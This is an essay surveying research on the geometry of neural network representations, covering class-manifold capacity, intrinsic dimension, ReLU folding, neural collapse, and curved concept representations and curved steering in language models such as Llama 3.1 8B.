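Training produced these changes. In an untrained AlexNet, capacity hardly improved with depth. The improvement also disappeared when Cohen and colleagues assigned the images to classes at random. In pixel space, the real classes looked much like random sets of points, for which the theory gives a radius of about 1.46.

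None of this shows that the manifolds became flatter. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky noted in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) that linear classification depends only on the convex hulls of the manifolds. A hyperplane with a whole circle on one side also has the filled disc on that side, so circles and the discs they enclose have the same capacity. Cohen and colleagues replaced each manifold with a ball of the same effective radius and dimension, and the capacities agreed well. They also found that enlarging each manifold about its centre without changing its shape lowered the capacity, so shrinking the manifolds must raise it even if they become no flatter.

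Curvature can still affect capacity indirectly, because a bent manifold has a hull with more dimensions than a flat one. The hull of a quarter circle has two dimensions, while that of a straight segment has one. A network can therefore reduce *D* by flattening the manifold or by discarding a source of variation, such as the lighting. Either could explain the fall from 80 to 20 in AlexNet.

### Low intrinsic dimension, many linear directions

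*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence that curvature survives. It estimates intrinsic dimension by comparing each data point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Doubling a ball's radius in *d* dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^d$, so the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the points. That is half the points on a line and about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions.

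In nearly all of 14 image classifiers, the estimate rose through the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked between 100 and 120, roughly a third of the way through. It fell to between about 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer, and the networks with lower values there made fewer errors on new images (correlation 0.94). In a small network trained on MNIST digits with shuffled labels, where there was nothing general to learn, the estimate rose in the later layers.

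Ansuini and colleagues also counted the straight directions needed to cover 90% of the variance. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, they found about 200, while the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 18. A flat 18-dimensional manifold would vary along only 18 straight directions, so a natural explanation for the extra directions is that the manifold bends through them, like the one-dimensional curve with ten coordinates described earlier.

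An estimator that always gave low estimates would produce the same gap between linear and intrinsic dimension. To check for this, Ansuini and colleagues generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the real representations, which makes the two indistinguishable to principal component analysis, but with no curvature. The neighbour-based estimate for the cloud was two orders of magnitude higher than for the real data and kept growing with the sample size. Training did not close the gap either, since it lowered the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer but left the profile of linear dimension across the layers much the same as in an untrained network. They concluded that the key to linear separability seems to be a falling intrinsic dimension "rather than gradual flattening".

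But clustering could also cause the gap, even without curvature. Suppose the data consist of ten short straight segments in ten-dimensional space, each along its own axis. Each segment is one-dimensional, but together they need nine directions to cover 90% of the variance. The Gaussian control does not rule out this case, because a Gaussian cloud has no separate pieces. Brown and colleagues found evidence that image datasets consist of disconnected manifolds, so some of the gap probably comes from clustering. Measuring one object category at a time reduces the problem, but a category can itself contain several clusters.

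A network's layers cannot increase the true intrinsic dimension, so the early rise needs a different explanation. Ansuini and colleagues reproduced the rise in the small network by adding a random amount of brightness to each digit. This stretched the data along one direction, and the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to 3. A long ribbon sampled at a few points looks like a line, and *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect for any manifold with one greatly stretched coordinate. When early layers remove the stretch, the other dimensions become detectable again and the estimate rises.

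Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rise and fall with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. In the early layers of language models, the distances to near and farther neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios approach 1 and the estimate goes up. This makes the exact size of the gap in VGG-16 hard to interpret. But the spread of variance can't account for the gap, because the Gaussian cloud had the same spread and a far higher estimate. Curvature and clustering are the likely candidates for what keeps the estimate for the real data low.

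### Folding

*Origami in N dimensions* (Keup and Helias, 2022) describes how a network could make classes separable by adding curvature. A layer's weighted sums can rotate, stretch and shift the data but keep straight lines straight, so only the nonlinear function can make inseparable classes separable. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

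Suppose the data are numbers between −3 and 3. Class A lies between −1 and 1, and class B lies below −2 and above 2. No single threshold separates them, because B is on both sides of A. Now feed each number *x* into two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x)$$

The number 2 becomes the point (2, 0), and −2 becomes (0, 2). The two units fold the line at zero into a right angle. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ equals the absolute value of *x*, which is at most 1 for class A and at least 2 for class B, so the straight line $h_1 + h_2 = 1.5$ separates the two classes.

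The layer made the classes separable by folding the straight line of data into one with a sharp crease, which made the data less flat. For example, the midpoint between the representations of −3 and 3 is (1.5, 1.5), which is not on the folded line.

The same method works in two dimensions. Suppose the data is shaped like a fried egg, with one class in a disc of radius 1 (the yolk) and the other in a surrounding ring that begins at radius 1.5 (the white). Folding both coordinates takes four units, whose outputs add up to |*x*| + |*y*|. This sum never exceeds 1.42 in the yolk and is never below 1.5 in the white, so a hyperplane at 1.45 separates the two. Keup and Helias trained a network with only three hidden units on a similar problem, and a plane then correctly classified all of the yolk and 96.8% of the white.

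Folding requires a layer with more units than the data have dimensions. Otherwise, the ReLU maps different points to the same place and loses information. The extra dimensions let each layer fold data that earlier layers have already folded. Keup and Helias compare this to a theorem about paper, which guarantees that any straight-sided shapes drawn on a sheet can be separated with one straight cut after suitable folding. In this account the network adds folds to the sheet, whereas in the textbook analogy it smooths out a crumpled ball.

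Keup and Helias looked for folds in a network trained to classify poker hands, which had ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units. The number of directions in which the data varied grew strongly in both hidden layers, as expected if the layers fold the data. A useful fold should also leave one class near the crease and another on both sides of it, so the input to the unit that makes the fold should have two peaks for the second class. Units with this pattern were more common after training than before, and switching off ten of them reduced accuracy much more than switching off ten others. However, the angle between a unit's hyperplane and the data did not distinguish these units from the rest.

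Keup and Helias used a small task and did not test large image classifiers. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of single operations in AlexNet and VGG-16, and their results are consistent with Keup and Helias's account. ReLU operations usually increased the effective dimension of the class manifolds, and pooling operations, which merge neighbouring units, reduced it. Folding may therefore help to separate the classes even in a network that compresses them overall.

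### Collapse looks like flatness

The extreme case of compression is neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents in image classifiers. It appears when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training set. In the last hidden layer, the spread within each class keeps falling relative to the spread between classes, until the points in each class lie close to their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, move towards equal lengths and equal angles between each pair. With three classes the angles approach 120 degrees, and with ten classes about 96 degrees. The classifier ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean.

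*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the conditions for this arrangement, including training past zero error and having at most one more class than the representation has dimensions. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens with representations of a few thousand dimensions, so they usually cannot reach the exact arrangement. The measurements of shrinking within classes come from training images, and new images may stay more spread out.

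A fully collapsed class would pass any test of flatness or convexity, because a point is trivially both. A partly collapsed class is more misleading. If a class forms a quarter circle of radius 1, the midpoint between its two ends lies 0.29 from the nearest data. Shrinking the class to a hundredth of its size reduces that distance to 0.0029. If the distances between classes stay the same, the midpoint now seems to lie on the data, even though the shape has not changed and the curvature (1 divided by the radius) has risen from 1 to 100. This shrinking would look like flattening in an interpolation test that measures only the distance from the midpoint to the nearest data.

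The two views also have different implications for interpolation between classes. Bengio and colleagues expected plausible data to fill more of the space in deeper layers. After collapse, the data occupy a few isolated points with empty space between them, and nothing in a classifier's training determines what the midpoint of two classes should represent.

### Telling separation from flattening

Supporters of the unfolding view can accept most of this evidence and still argue that separation and flattening happen together. The flat sheets in DiCarlo and Cox's simulation are separable, and flattening a class manifold reduces the dimension of its hull, the kind of change Cohen and colleagues found to matter most. Li and Wang (2023), in *Toward a Geometric Theory of Manifold Untangling*, treat the two as complementary. In their account, embedding the data in more dimensions helps distinguish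 different objects, and flattening makes the representation tolerant of changes in an object. Folding in early layers and flattening in later ones would fit this account.

The reply is plausible, but it depends on what "flattening" means. Li and Wang define the aim of flattening as reducing the number of directions with significant variance. Collapse and discarding the lighting also reduce this number, so a fall in it is not evidence of lower extrinsic curvature.

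A better test would follow one object through the layers. An experimenter would photograph a cup at small steps through a quarter turn and, in each layer, join the successive representations into a path. They would then divide the path's length by the distance from other objects and, separately, by the straight-line distance between the path's ends. The second ratio does not depend on the path's size. It is 1 for a straight path and 1.11 for a quarter circle.

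If the network flattens the manifold, the ratio should fall towards 1 while the path stays reasonably long. If the network only shrinks the manifold, the path should get shorter but the ratio stay the same. Folding should raise the ratio even as the classes become easier to separate. In the example with two ReLU units, the path from −3 to 3 has a ratio of 1 before the fold and 1.41 after it.

It would also be useful to check whether a linear rule can recover the cup's angle, because a collapsed representation no longer contains it. Success would not prove that the representation is flat, though, because a linear rule can also recover the angle fairly well from a curved path. On a quarter circle, for example, the difference between the two coordinates rises steadily with the angle. Cohen and colleagues tested their networks on image families much like the cup series, made by shifting or shearing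 a single picture. They reported capacity, radius, dimension and correlation, so answering the question of curvature requires studies that measure it directly.

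## The curved-representation view: language models keep concepts on curves

On the separation view, a network can leave its classes curved. The useful-curvature view adds that the curvature affects the network's output. Most of the evidence for this second view comes from language models.

### Directions and loops

Much research on the inner workings of language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents each concept as a direction in feature space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a simple model assigns to words. The step from "king" to "queen" is close to the step from "man" to "woman", so researchers can treat it as a gender direction and add it to the vectors of other words. They steer language models in the same way, by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.

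*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Weekdays are a standard counterexample to the strong version. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the seven days lie around a loop, as do those for the twelve months.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked at Mistral's loops in three dimensions instead of the usual two and saw that they also weave up and down. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the years 1900 to 1999 lie on an open curve that bends in a similar way. They measured each year's position along the curve by moving from 1900 through neighbouring points. The resulting order matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank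 correlation above 0.99.

They also worked out what distance along such a curve could mean. Suppose the activations have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between two nearby activations *u* and *v* depends only on the distance *d* between the concepts, such as the number of days between two dates. Then, for small *d* and some constant *k*,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v) \approx k^2 d^2$$

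so a small step along the curve has length *kd*. Adding up many small steps makes the length along the curve proportional to the distance between the concepts. This leaves the shape of the curve open, since a gentle arc and a tight coil could both satisfy it.

Dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model fit this prediction (correlation 0.97). Years in GPT-2 did not fit at first because recent years were too far apart, but they fit well (correlation 0.99) once Modell and colleagues measured time by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are more than four times as far apart as 1900 and 1910.

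### Where the curves come from

A concept curve can form without a deep network. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports loops of months and open curves of years in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. These embeddings depend only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. The researchers trace the curves to a symmetry in these counts. How much more often two months appear together than chance would predict depends mainly on the interval between them, and hardly at all on which months they are.

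In their theory, the dot product of two word vectors reproduces this excess. For example, suppose the dot product is 1 for a year with itself, 0.5 for years a decade apart, and 0.25 for years two decades apart. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2 minus twice their dot product, so the distance is 1 for years a decade apart and 1.22 for years two decades apart. If the years lay on a straight line, the second distance would be 2. Any three years spaced a decade apart therefore form a triangle, and the whole century forms a curve. Karkada and colleagues found that this kind of exponential fall-off describes both months and years well.

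For the months, the symmetry also determines the shape of the loop. The table of dot products has the same numbers in every row, shifted by one place each time, and such a table breaks down into waves. If *x* runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the vector for a month is, up to a constant factor,

$$w(x) = (a_1 \cos \pi x,\ a_1 \sin \pi x,\ a_2 \cos 2\pi x,\ a_2 \sin 2\pi x,\ \dots), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}}$$

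where σ sets how slowly the dot products fall off. The first pair of coordinates traces a circle once a year. The next pair goes around twice, with a smaller amplitude, and the later pairs are smaller still. This would explain why the loops look like circles in two dimensions and weave when a third is added. Years follow similar waves that do not close up, which gives an open curve. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. Transposing and inverting musical chords, for instance, leads to the circle of fifths in the embeddings of chords.

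Karkada and colleagues deleted all the counts of one month appearing with another, and the remaining data still produced a circle of months in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) They attribute this to a large part of the vocabulary being seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more often with December than with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

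Two observations suggest that language models do more with curves than inherit them from word counts. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular through the layers of a language model, so the layers don't just preserve the loop. Wurgaft and colleagues also found curved arrangements that training data could not have supplied. They assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the cells of a 5 by 5 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of 2,048 words visited by a random walk on the grid. The activations formed a dome-shaped sheet with the layout of the grid, which must have come from the prompt.

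### What a network gains from bending

If a concept's value *z* runs along a straight segment, a weighted sum in the next layer can only rise steadily with *z*, fall steadily or stay constant, so it cannot peak at a middle value. If the segment is bent into the curve (*z*, *z*²), the next layer can compute the weighted sum *z* − *z*², which is highest at *z* = 0.5 and falls off on both sides. Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend their curves through extra dimensions for this reason, since each added dimension lets the next layer compute more functions of *z* with a weighted sum.

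Curves also help with comparisons. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, compare things by computing dot products. Two points at angles *a* and *b* on a circle of radius 1 have the dot product cos(*a* − *b*), which is highest when the angles match. Rotating one of the points before taking the dot product moves the peak to any chosen gap between *a* and *b*. Two numbers *a* and *b* on a straight line through zero have the dot product *ab*, which is large when both numbers are large, whether or not they match.

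Anthropic researchers describe a computation of this kind in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue a text whose lines have a fixed width, which requires it to judge whether the next word still fits. Attention heads estimate the distance to the end of the line by "twisting" the model's curve of character counts. The researchers also broke the activations down into separate features and found that families of features cover the curve piece by piece, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, also reports features that peak at a certain position in the line instead of rising steadily along it.

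Bending also gives a concept's values more room. Twenty values spread evenly over a straight segment from −1 to 1 are 0.11 apart. Neighbouring values are 0.31 apart if the twenty are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, although no vector is longer than 1 in either case. The circle therefore allows almost three times as much noise before neighbouring values are confused. Lengthening the segment would not help much, because language models usually rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer processes them.

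But spacing alone cannot explain the curves. Twenty values on twenty perpendicular axes would be 1.41 apart, so a network that only maximized spacing would spread the values over as many dimensions as possible. It would then use twenty dimensions for one concept, and Tuesday would be no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. A curve keeps neighbouring values similar and uses only a few dimensions, while still leaving more room between values than a straight segment.

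### Steering along the curve in Llama 3.1 8B

These arguments show that curvature could help a network, but not that networks rely on it. Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does by changing its activations while it answered simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. The answers were weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet or people's ages. They recorded the activations at layer 28 of 32, averaged them over all questions with the same correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curves for weekdays and months were loops, and those for letters and ages were open.

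They then drew a second curve through the model's outputs. For a weekday question, the output is a set of probabilities for the seven days, plus one for all other words. The model puts most of the probability on the right day and much of the rest on the days next to it, so the outputs also form a loop. Distances along the two curves agreed closely. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, especially for ages.

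For the steering test, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. At each step, they substituted it for the model's own activation and let the model finish its computation. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and around the middle, words that were not weekdays sometimes got more probability than any day. Over the whole path, the outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far from the curve of natural outputs on straight paths as on curved ones.

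In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and used an optimizer to search for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The search moved towards the fitted activation curve in all four tasks, though less so for ages. If the shape of that curve did not matter, the search could have ended almost anywhere.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
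|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 49 | 84 | 48 | 909 |
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match with the fitted curve (R²), reverse test | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
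| Match with the fitted curve (R²), straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the points for letters and ages. The length of any path that visits points in a given order grows with the number of points it passes, so the lengths along two such paths would correlate well even if the points were scattered at random. The weekday and month results are better evidence because their order came from the activations.

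The smooth transitions on the curved path also come partly from how the curve was constructed, because it passes through the average activation for Tuesday, which makes the model answer "Tuesday". The failure of the straight path is more informative, because if the days lay on a straight line, the straight path from Monday to Thursday would also have passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation on the straight path but only its 64 main components on the curved path, leaving the rest as the prompt had set it. This may explain some of the difference in naturalness.

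The reverse test avoids these problems because the search had no access to the fitted curve. For months, letters and ages, the optimizer was also penalized slightly for changing the length of the activation vector. A straight line between two points on a circle passes closer to the centre than the points themselves, so this penalty alone could have pushed the path outwards. The weekday result is the strongest in the study because that search had no such penalty and still reached 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line.

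One explanation for these results is that the model has to give distinct answers. An even mix of the outputs for Monday and Wednesday gives each day about half the probability, which is different from an answer of "Tuesday". The outputs therefore cannot lie on a straight line, and activations four layers from the end may be curved because they have to produce such outputs. The curvature would still be useful, but the result might not extend to concepts that a model uses without naming them. Wurgaft and colleagues list more abstract concepts, such as a tendency to refuse requests, as future work.

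### A video model and a number task

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small network that predicts the next frame in a video of a simulated car rocking back and forth to get out of a valley. The activations follow a curve as the car's position changes, and the curve almost closes on itself because the activations are similar when the car is at the far wall and when it is at the goal. The correlation between activation distances and output distances was 0.99 when activation distances were measured along the curve and 0.06 when they were measured in a straight line.

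That 0.99 is weak evidence, because the network does not output probabilities for the car's position. Wurgaft and colleagues computed them from how close each activation was to the average activation for each position, so some agreement was inevitable. The decoded pictures are more convincing. In pictures decoded along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill, whereas along the straight line it became blurred or hard to place and then jumped to its destination. In 2012, Bengio and colleagues took a plausible midpoint as a sign of unfolding, and by that test this network has not unfolded the car's positions. Yet a linear rule still recovered the position well from the activations (R² of about 0.95), as it can on a quarter circle.

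Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found the same combination in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely matched that bell curve. They then varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and the activations traced a smooth, strongly bent curve. Varying the standard deviation instead gave another curve.

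A linear classifier identified which of nine means the model had inferred, with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a rule trained to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked less well the further along the curve the pair of means lay. If the means lay on a straight line, a single direction would separate every pair.

Steering affected the spread of the model's predictions as well as their mean. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions at 500 were much too spread out, while moving along the curve kept the spread close to 100. However, the model also makes broad predictions without steering. When the numbers in the list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predictions broadened and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. A straight path may therefore take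 the model through something like its normal state of uncertainty, which would make the result less "unnatural" than it seems.

### Personas and behavioural traits

Most traits that people want to steer lack the obvious order of weekdays and bell curves. Two studies from 2026 test curved steering on such traits, and they agree only partly with Wurgaft and colleagues.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) steered two small language models towards or away from traits such as power-seeking. Their method maps the activations into a space that includes products of coordinates, moves them in a straight line there, and maps the result back, so the path through the original activation space is curved. This generally worked better than steering in a straight line through the original space. In tests on artificial data, the advantage grew as they increased the data's curvature.

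Their evidence that real activations are curved is weaker. They found that the ratio of shortest-path length to straight-line length was well above 1 and differed from trait to trait. But they measured the straight lines between the codes of an autoencoder trained on the activations, and those codes can have any scale. If the decoder doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even for flat data.

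In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) had three language models play about 2,000 characters, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and recorded the average activation for each. They then compared a given character with two others and checked how often the one with the closer activation was also the one that behaved more like it. This was true 61 to 62% of the time when they used straight-line distance and 66 to 68% when they used distance along the manifold, compared with 50% for guessing.

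Curvature accounts for only part of this gain of five to six points. Xu and colleagues also tried a flat measure that gives more weight to directions in which characters rarely differ, which alone gained 2.2 to 2.4 points. For steering, the curved path clearly helped with pairs of characters for which the shortest path along the manifold was much longer than the straight line. In Llama, the coherence score for these pairs rose from 0.58 to 0.72. Where the manifold was nearly flat, the methods performed about equally well.

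These results support the claim that straight steering fails where the representation bends, but they also suggest that large parts of it hardly bend. Xu and colleagues recommend curved steering for 60% of pairs, and even that figure may be too high. They measured distance along the manifold by stepping between neighbouring characters. With 2,000 characters spread over roughly 20 dimensions, such a route zigzags, so it would be longer than the straight line even if the data were flat.

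### The case for directions

Supporters of the linear representation hypothesis can accept the loops and still point out that many other concepts behave linearly. Lee and colleagues list directions for the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, political leaning and the release dates of books, among many others. In Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening a single direction made the model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Many of these concepts are either present or absent, or vary by degree, and neither kind requires a curve.

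Curves are nearly straight between close neighbours, as on the quarter circle, so small steering steps along a straight direction can work well even when large ones fail. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear rule can recover a word's position on its curve, with an error that shrinks as the rule uses more of the waves. The finding that a linear rule can read off the year is therefore consistent with both views.

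Some researchers have widened the hypothesis to include curves. In the version that Modell and colleagues use, the activation for an input *x* is a sum with one term for each concept *f* present in it:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_f \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

Here $\rho_f(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $v_f(x)$ is a unit vector in a small subspace specific to that concept. If $v_f$ is the same for every input, the concept is a direction, as in the original hypothesis. For weekdays, $v_f$ moves around a loop as the day changes. Different concepts still add linearly, but the values of a single concept can lie on a curve.

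The strong version of the hypothesis would fit the loop if one counted the loop's two coordinates as two separate linear concepts. It would then rule nothing out, because any arrangement of points is linear in this sense if one allows enough coordinates. Lee and colleagues argue that one can test a claim of linearity only after specifying the model, the layer, the concept and the data. The choice of concept can decide the outcome, because a concept that looks nonlinear may be one that the network doesn't use. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear rules identified pieces as black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy.

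A change of concept of this kind seems unlikely to remove the curves for letters and ages, because their order is simple and relabelling the points would not move them. These curves are open, so a network could lay them out on a straight segment without losing information. Weekdays and months form closed loops, which no continuous, reversible map can turn into a convex set. Llama 3.1 8B does not straighten the letter and age curves at layer 28, which counts against unfolding as a general description of deep networks. It is less of a problem for Bengio's 2014 argument, which depends on a prior over codes. Next-word prediction includes no such prior, and it requires the model to tell every letter and every age apart.

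## Whether curvature falls with depth in trained networks

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their weekday and age curves at a single layer, so their results don't show whether earlier layers had flattened those curves or bent them further. Few studies have measured curvature layer by layer. Curvature fell with depth in deep belief networks and rose in image classifiers. In language models, one study found a rise followed by a plateau, and another found hardly any change. Much of the disagreement comes from the methods, because most curvature estimates also depend on things like the size of the activations or the number of data points.

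### Flattening in deep belief networks

Brahma, Wu and She (2016), in *Why Deep Learning Works*, treated flattening as a possible reason for the success of deep learning and measured it by comparing the geodesic distance between data points with the straight-line distance. They found that the data became flatter in the higher layers of deep belief networks. The ratio of the two distances is 1 on any flat, convex manifold. Like the ratio suggested earlier for the photographs of a cup, it does not depend on the size of the activations, so layers can be compared fairly.

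But a ratio above 1 does not always mean curvature. On the flat paper ring described earlier, the shortest path from (1.5, 0) to (−1.5, 0) is 1.23 times as long as the straight line, a higher ratio than the 1.11 of a quarter circle.

Geodesic distances estimated by stepping between neighbouring data points, as in the persona study by Xu and colleagues, also tend to be too long because the routes zigzag. On a flat square grid whose points are linked to their four nearest neighbours, the route between opposite corners is 1.41 times as long as the diagonal. On a ten-dimensional grid of the same kind, it is 3.16 times as long. A network could therefore lower the ratio by discarding some of the variation in its data, without reducing any curvature.

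Deep belief networks first learn to model their data without labels. Bengio's argument for flattening is about models of roughly this kind, so the result supports that argument but is weak evidence about classifiers.

### A circle in a random network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out how a circle changes as it passes through wide, untrained networks with random weights. They tracked the curve's local curvature κ, which for a circle is 1 divided by the radius, and its total turning, the angle through which its direction rotates along the whole curve. Enlarging a circle lowers κ but leaves the total turning at 360 degrees.

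In their theory, each layer multiplies small squared distances by an average factor $\chi_1$. Let *g* be the squared length of a small step along the curve. With both *g* and κ adjusted for the number of units in the layer,

$$g_l = \chi_1\, g_{l-1}, \qquad \kappa_l^2 = \frac{\kappa_{l-1}^2}{\chi_1} + \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1^2}$$

The first term for κ² is the old curvature, which stretching reduces. The second is new curvature from the bend in the layer's nonlinear function. The constant $\chi_2$ measures the strength of that bend.

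Suppose $\chi_1$ is 2, $\chi_2$ is 2/3 and κ starts at 1. The curvature each layer adds then exactly replaces what its stretching removes, so κ stays at 1. Each layer makes the curve 1.41 times as long, so after ten layers it is 32 times as long and turns through the same total angle as 32 circles. Simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer agreed with the formulas.

If $\chi_1$ is 1/2, the curve is 32 times shorter after ten layers, and κ has risen at least 32-fold, even for a curve that is still a perfect circle. Local curvature can therefore rise steeply in a network that only shrinks its data.

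Multiplying the two formulas shows what happens to the turning:

$$\kappa_l^2\, g_l = \kappa_{l-1}^2\, g_{l-1} + \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1}\, g_{l-1}$$

The added term is never negative, so in this theory random layers never straighten the circle. Any flattening of the data in a trained network must come from training.

Poole and colleagues also traced the flat decision boundary of a linear classifier on the last layer back to input space. The inputs that land on this boundary form a surface, and some of that surface's principal curvatures (the curvatures along its main directions of bending) grew exponentially with the network's depth. They present this as evidence that deep networks can "disentangle highly curved manifolds in input space into flat manifolds".

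Supporters of the unfolding view can therefore cite this paper for the boundary, which is highly curved at the input and flat in the last layer, while critics can cite it for the circle, which starts out simple and ends up tangled. The two results are compatible because they concern different manifolds. A linear classifier's boundary is always flat in the layer where the classifier operates, so any sufficiently nonlinear network will "flatten" it, trained or not. The data need not lie along that boundary. In the fried-egg example, a diamond-shaped boundary separates the yolk from the white. Folding maps this diamond into a flat hyperplane but also creases the sheet of data. The unfolding hypothesis is about the sheet, so the circle is the more relevant result, although it applies only to random weights.

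### Curvature around individual photographs

*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, by Kaufman and Azencot, reports the most detailed measurements of curvature in trained classifiers. It covers VGG and ResNet models trained on CIFAR, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs.

Their method uses the fact that a smooth manifold looks like a shallow bowl or saddle resting on its tangent plane. If *u* is a position in the tangent plane, the height of the manifold above it, in one perpendicular direction, is approximately

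$$y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top H u$$

where *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. On a circle of radius 2, for example, a point 0.2 along the tangent is 0.01 away from the circle, which gives *H* = 2 × 0.01 / 0.2² = 0.5, or 1 divided by the radius. Kaufman and Azencot fitted *H* to the neighbours of each data point and averaged the sizes of the curvatures.

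A fit of this kind needs many close neighbours. On a 20-dimensional manifold, *H* has 210 separate entries for every perpendicular direction, and the nearest real neighbours of a photograph are usually quite different pictures. Kaufman and Azencot therefore made artificial neighbours. The singular value decomposition writes a table of pixel values *X* as a sum of simple patterns,

$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{32} s_i\, a_i b_i^\top$$

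each weighted by a singular value $s_i$. The patterns with the smallest singular values add only faint detail. Setting every possible combination of the ten smallest values to zero gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 near-copies of each photograph, counting the original.

In the trained networks, curvature increased steeply in the first layers, stayed on a long plateau, and increased again at the end. In untrained networks it levelled off instead. The jump in curvature between the last two layers correlated strongly with how well a network generalized. The increase in curvature appears to contradict unfolding and contrasts with reports of nearly flat latent spaces in generative models, but it fits the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension that Ansuini and colleagues found.

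Kaufman and Azencot also compared training methods. Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of two photographs, with the labels averaged in the same proportions, made the middle layers flatter. Manifold mixup instead averages the representations in a randomly chosen layer. Surprisingly, it hardly changed the curvature, even though it acts directly on the hidden layers.

### What the artificial neighbours can show

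Each near-copy of a photograph is made by subtracting some of the same ten patterns from it, so the near-copies are the corners of a ten-dimensional box in pixel space. The box lies in a flat ten-dimensional plane, whatever the shape of the data manifold around the photograph. Low curvature at the start of the profile therefore follows from how the near-copies were made and does not show that the data manifold is flat there.

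The near-copies look almost the same as the original, so they probably lie close to the data manifold. But points can be close to a manifold without following its curvature. For example, a straight segment of length 0.2 that touches a circle of radius 1 at the segment's midpoint stays within 0.005 of the circle but has no curvature.

A little calculus shows why this matters. Let *x(u)* be a path along the data manifold in pixel space, and let *f* be the network up to some layer. The second derivative of the representation along the path has two parts:

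$$\frac{d^2}{du^2} f(x(u)) = f''(x)[x', x'] + f'(x)\, x''$$

The first part is bending that the network adds, and the second is bending that the path already had. To straighten a curved path, the network has to make the two parts cancel, except for any remainder that only changes the speed along the path. Along a straight line between near-copies, *x″* is zero, so this method can detect only the bending that the network adds.

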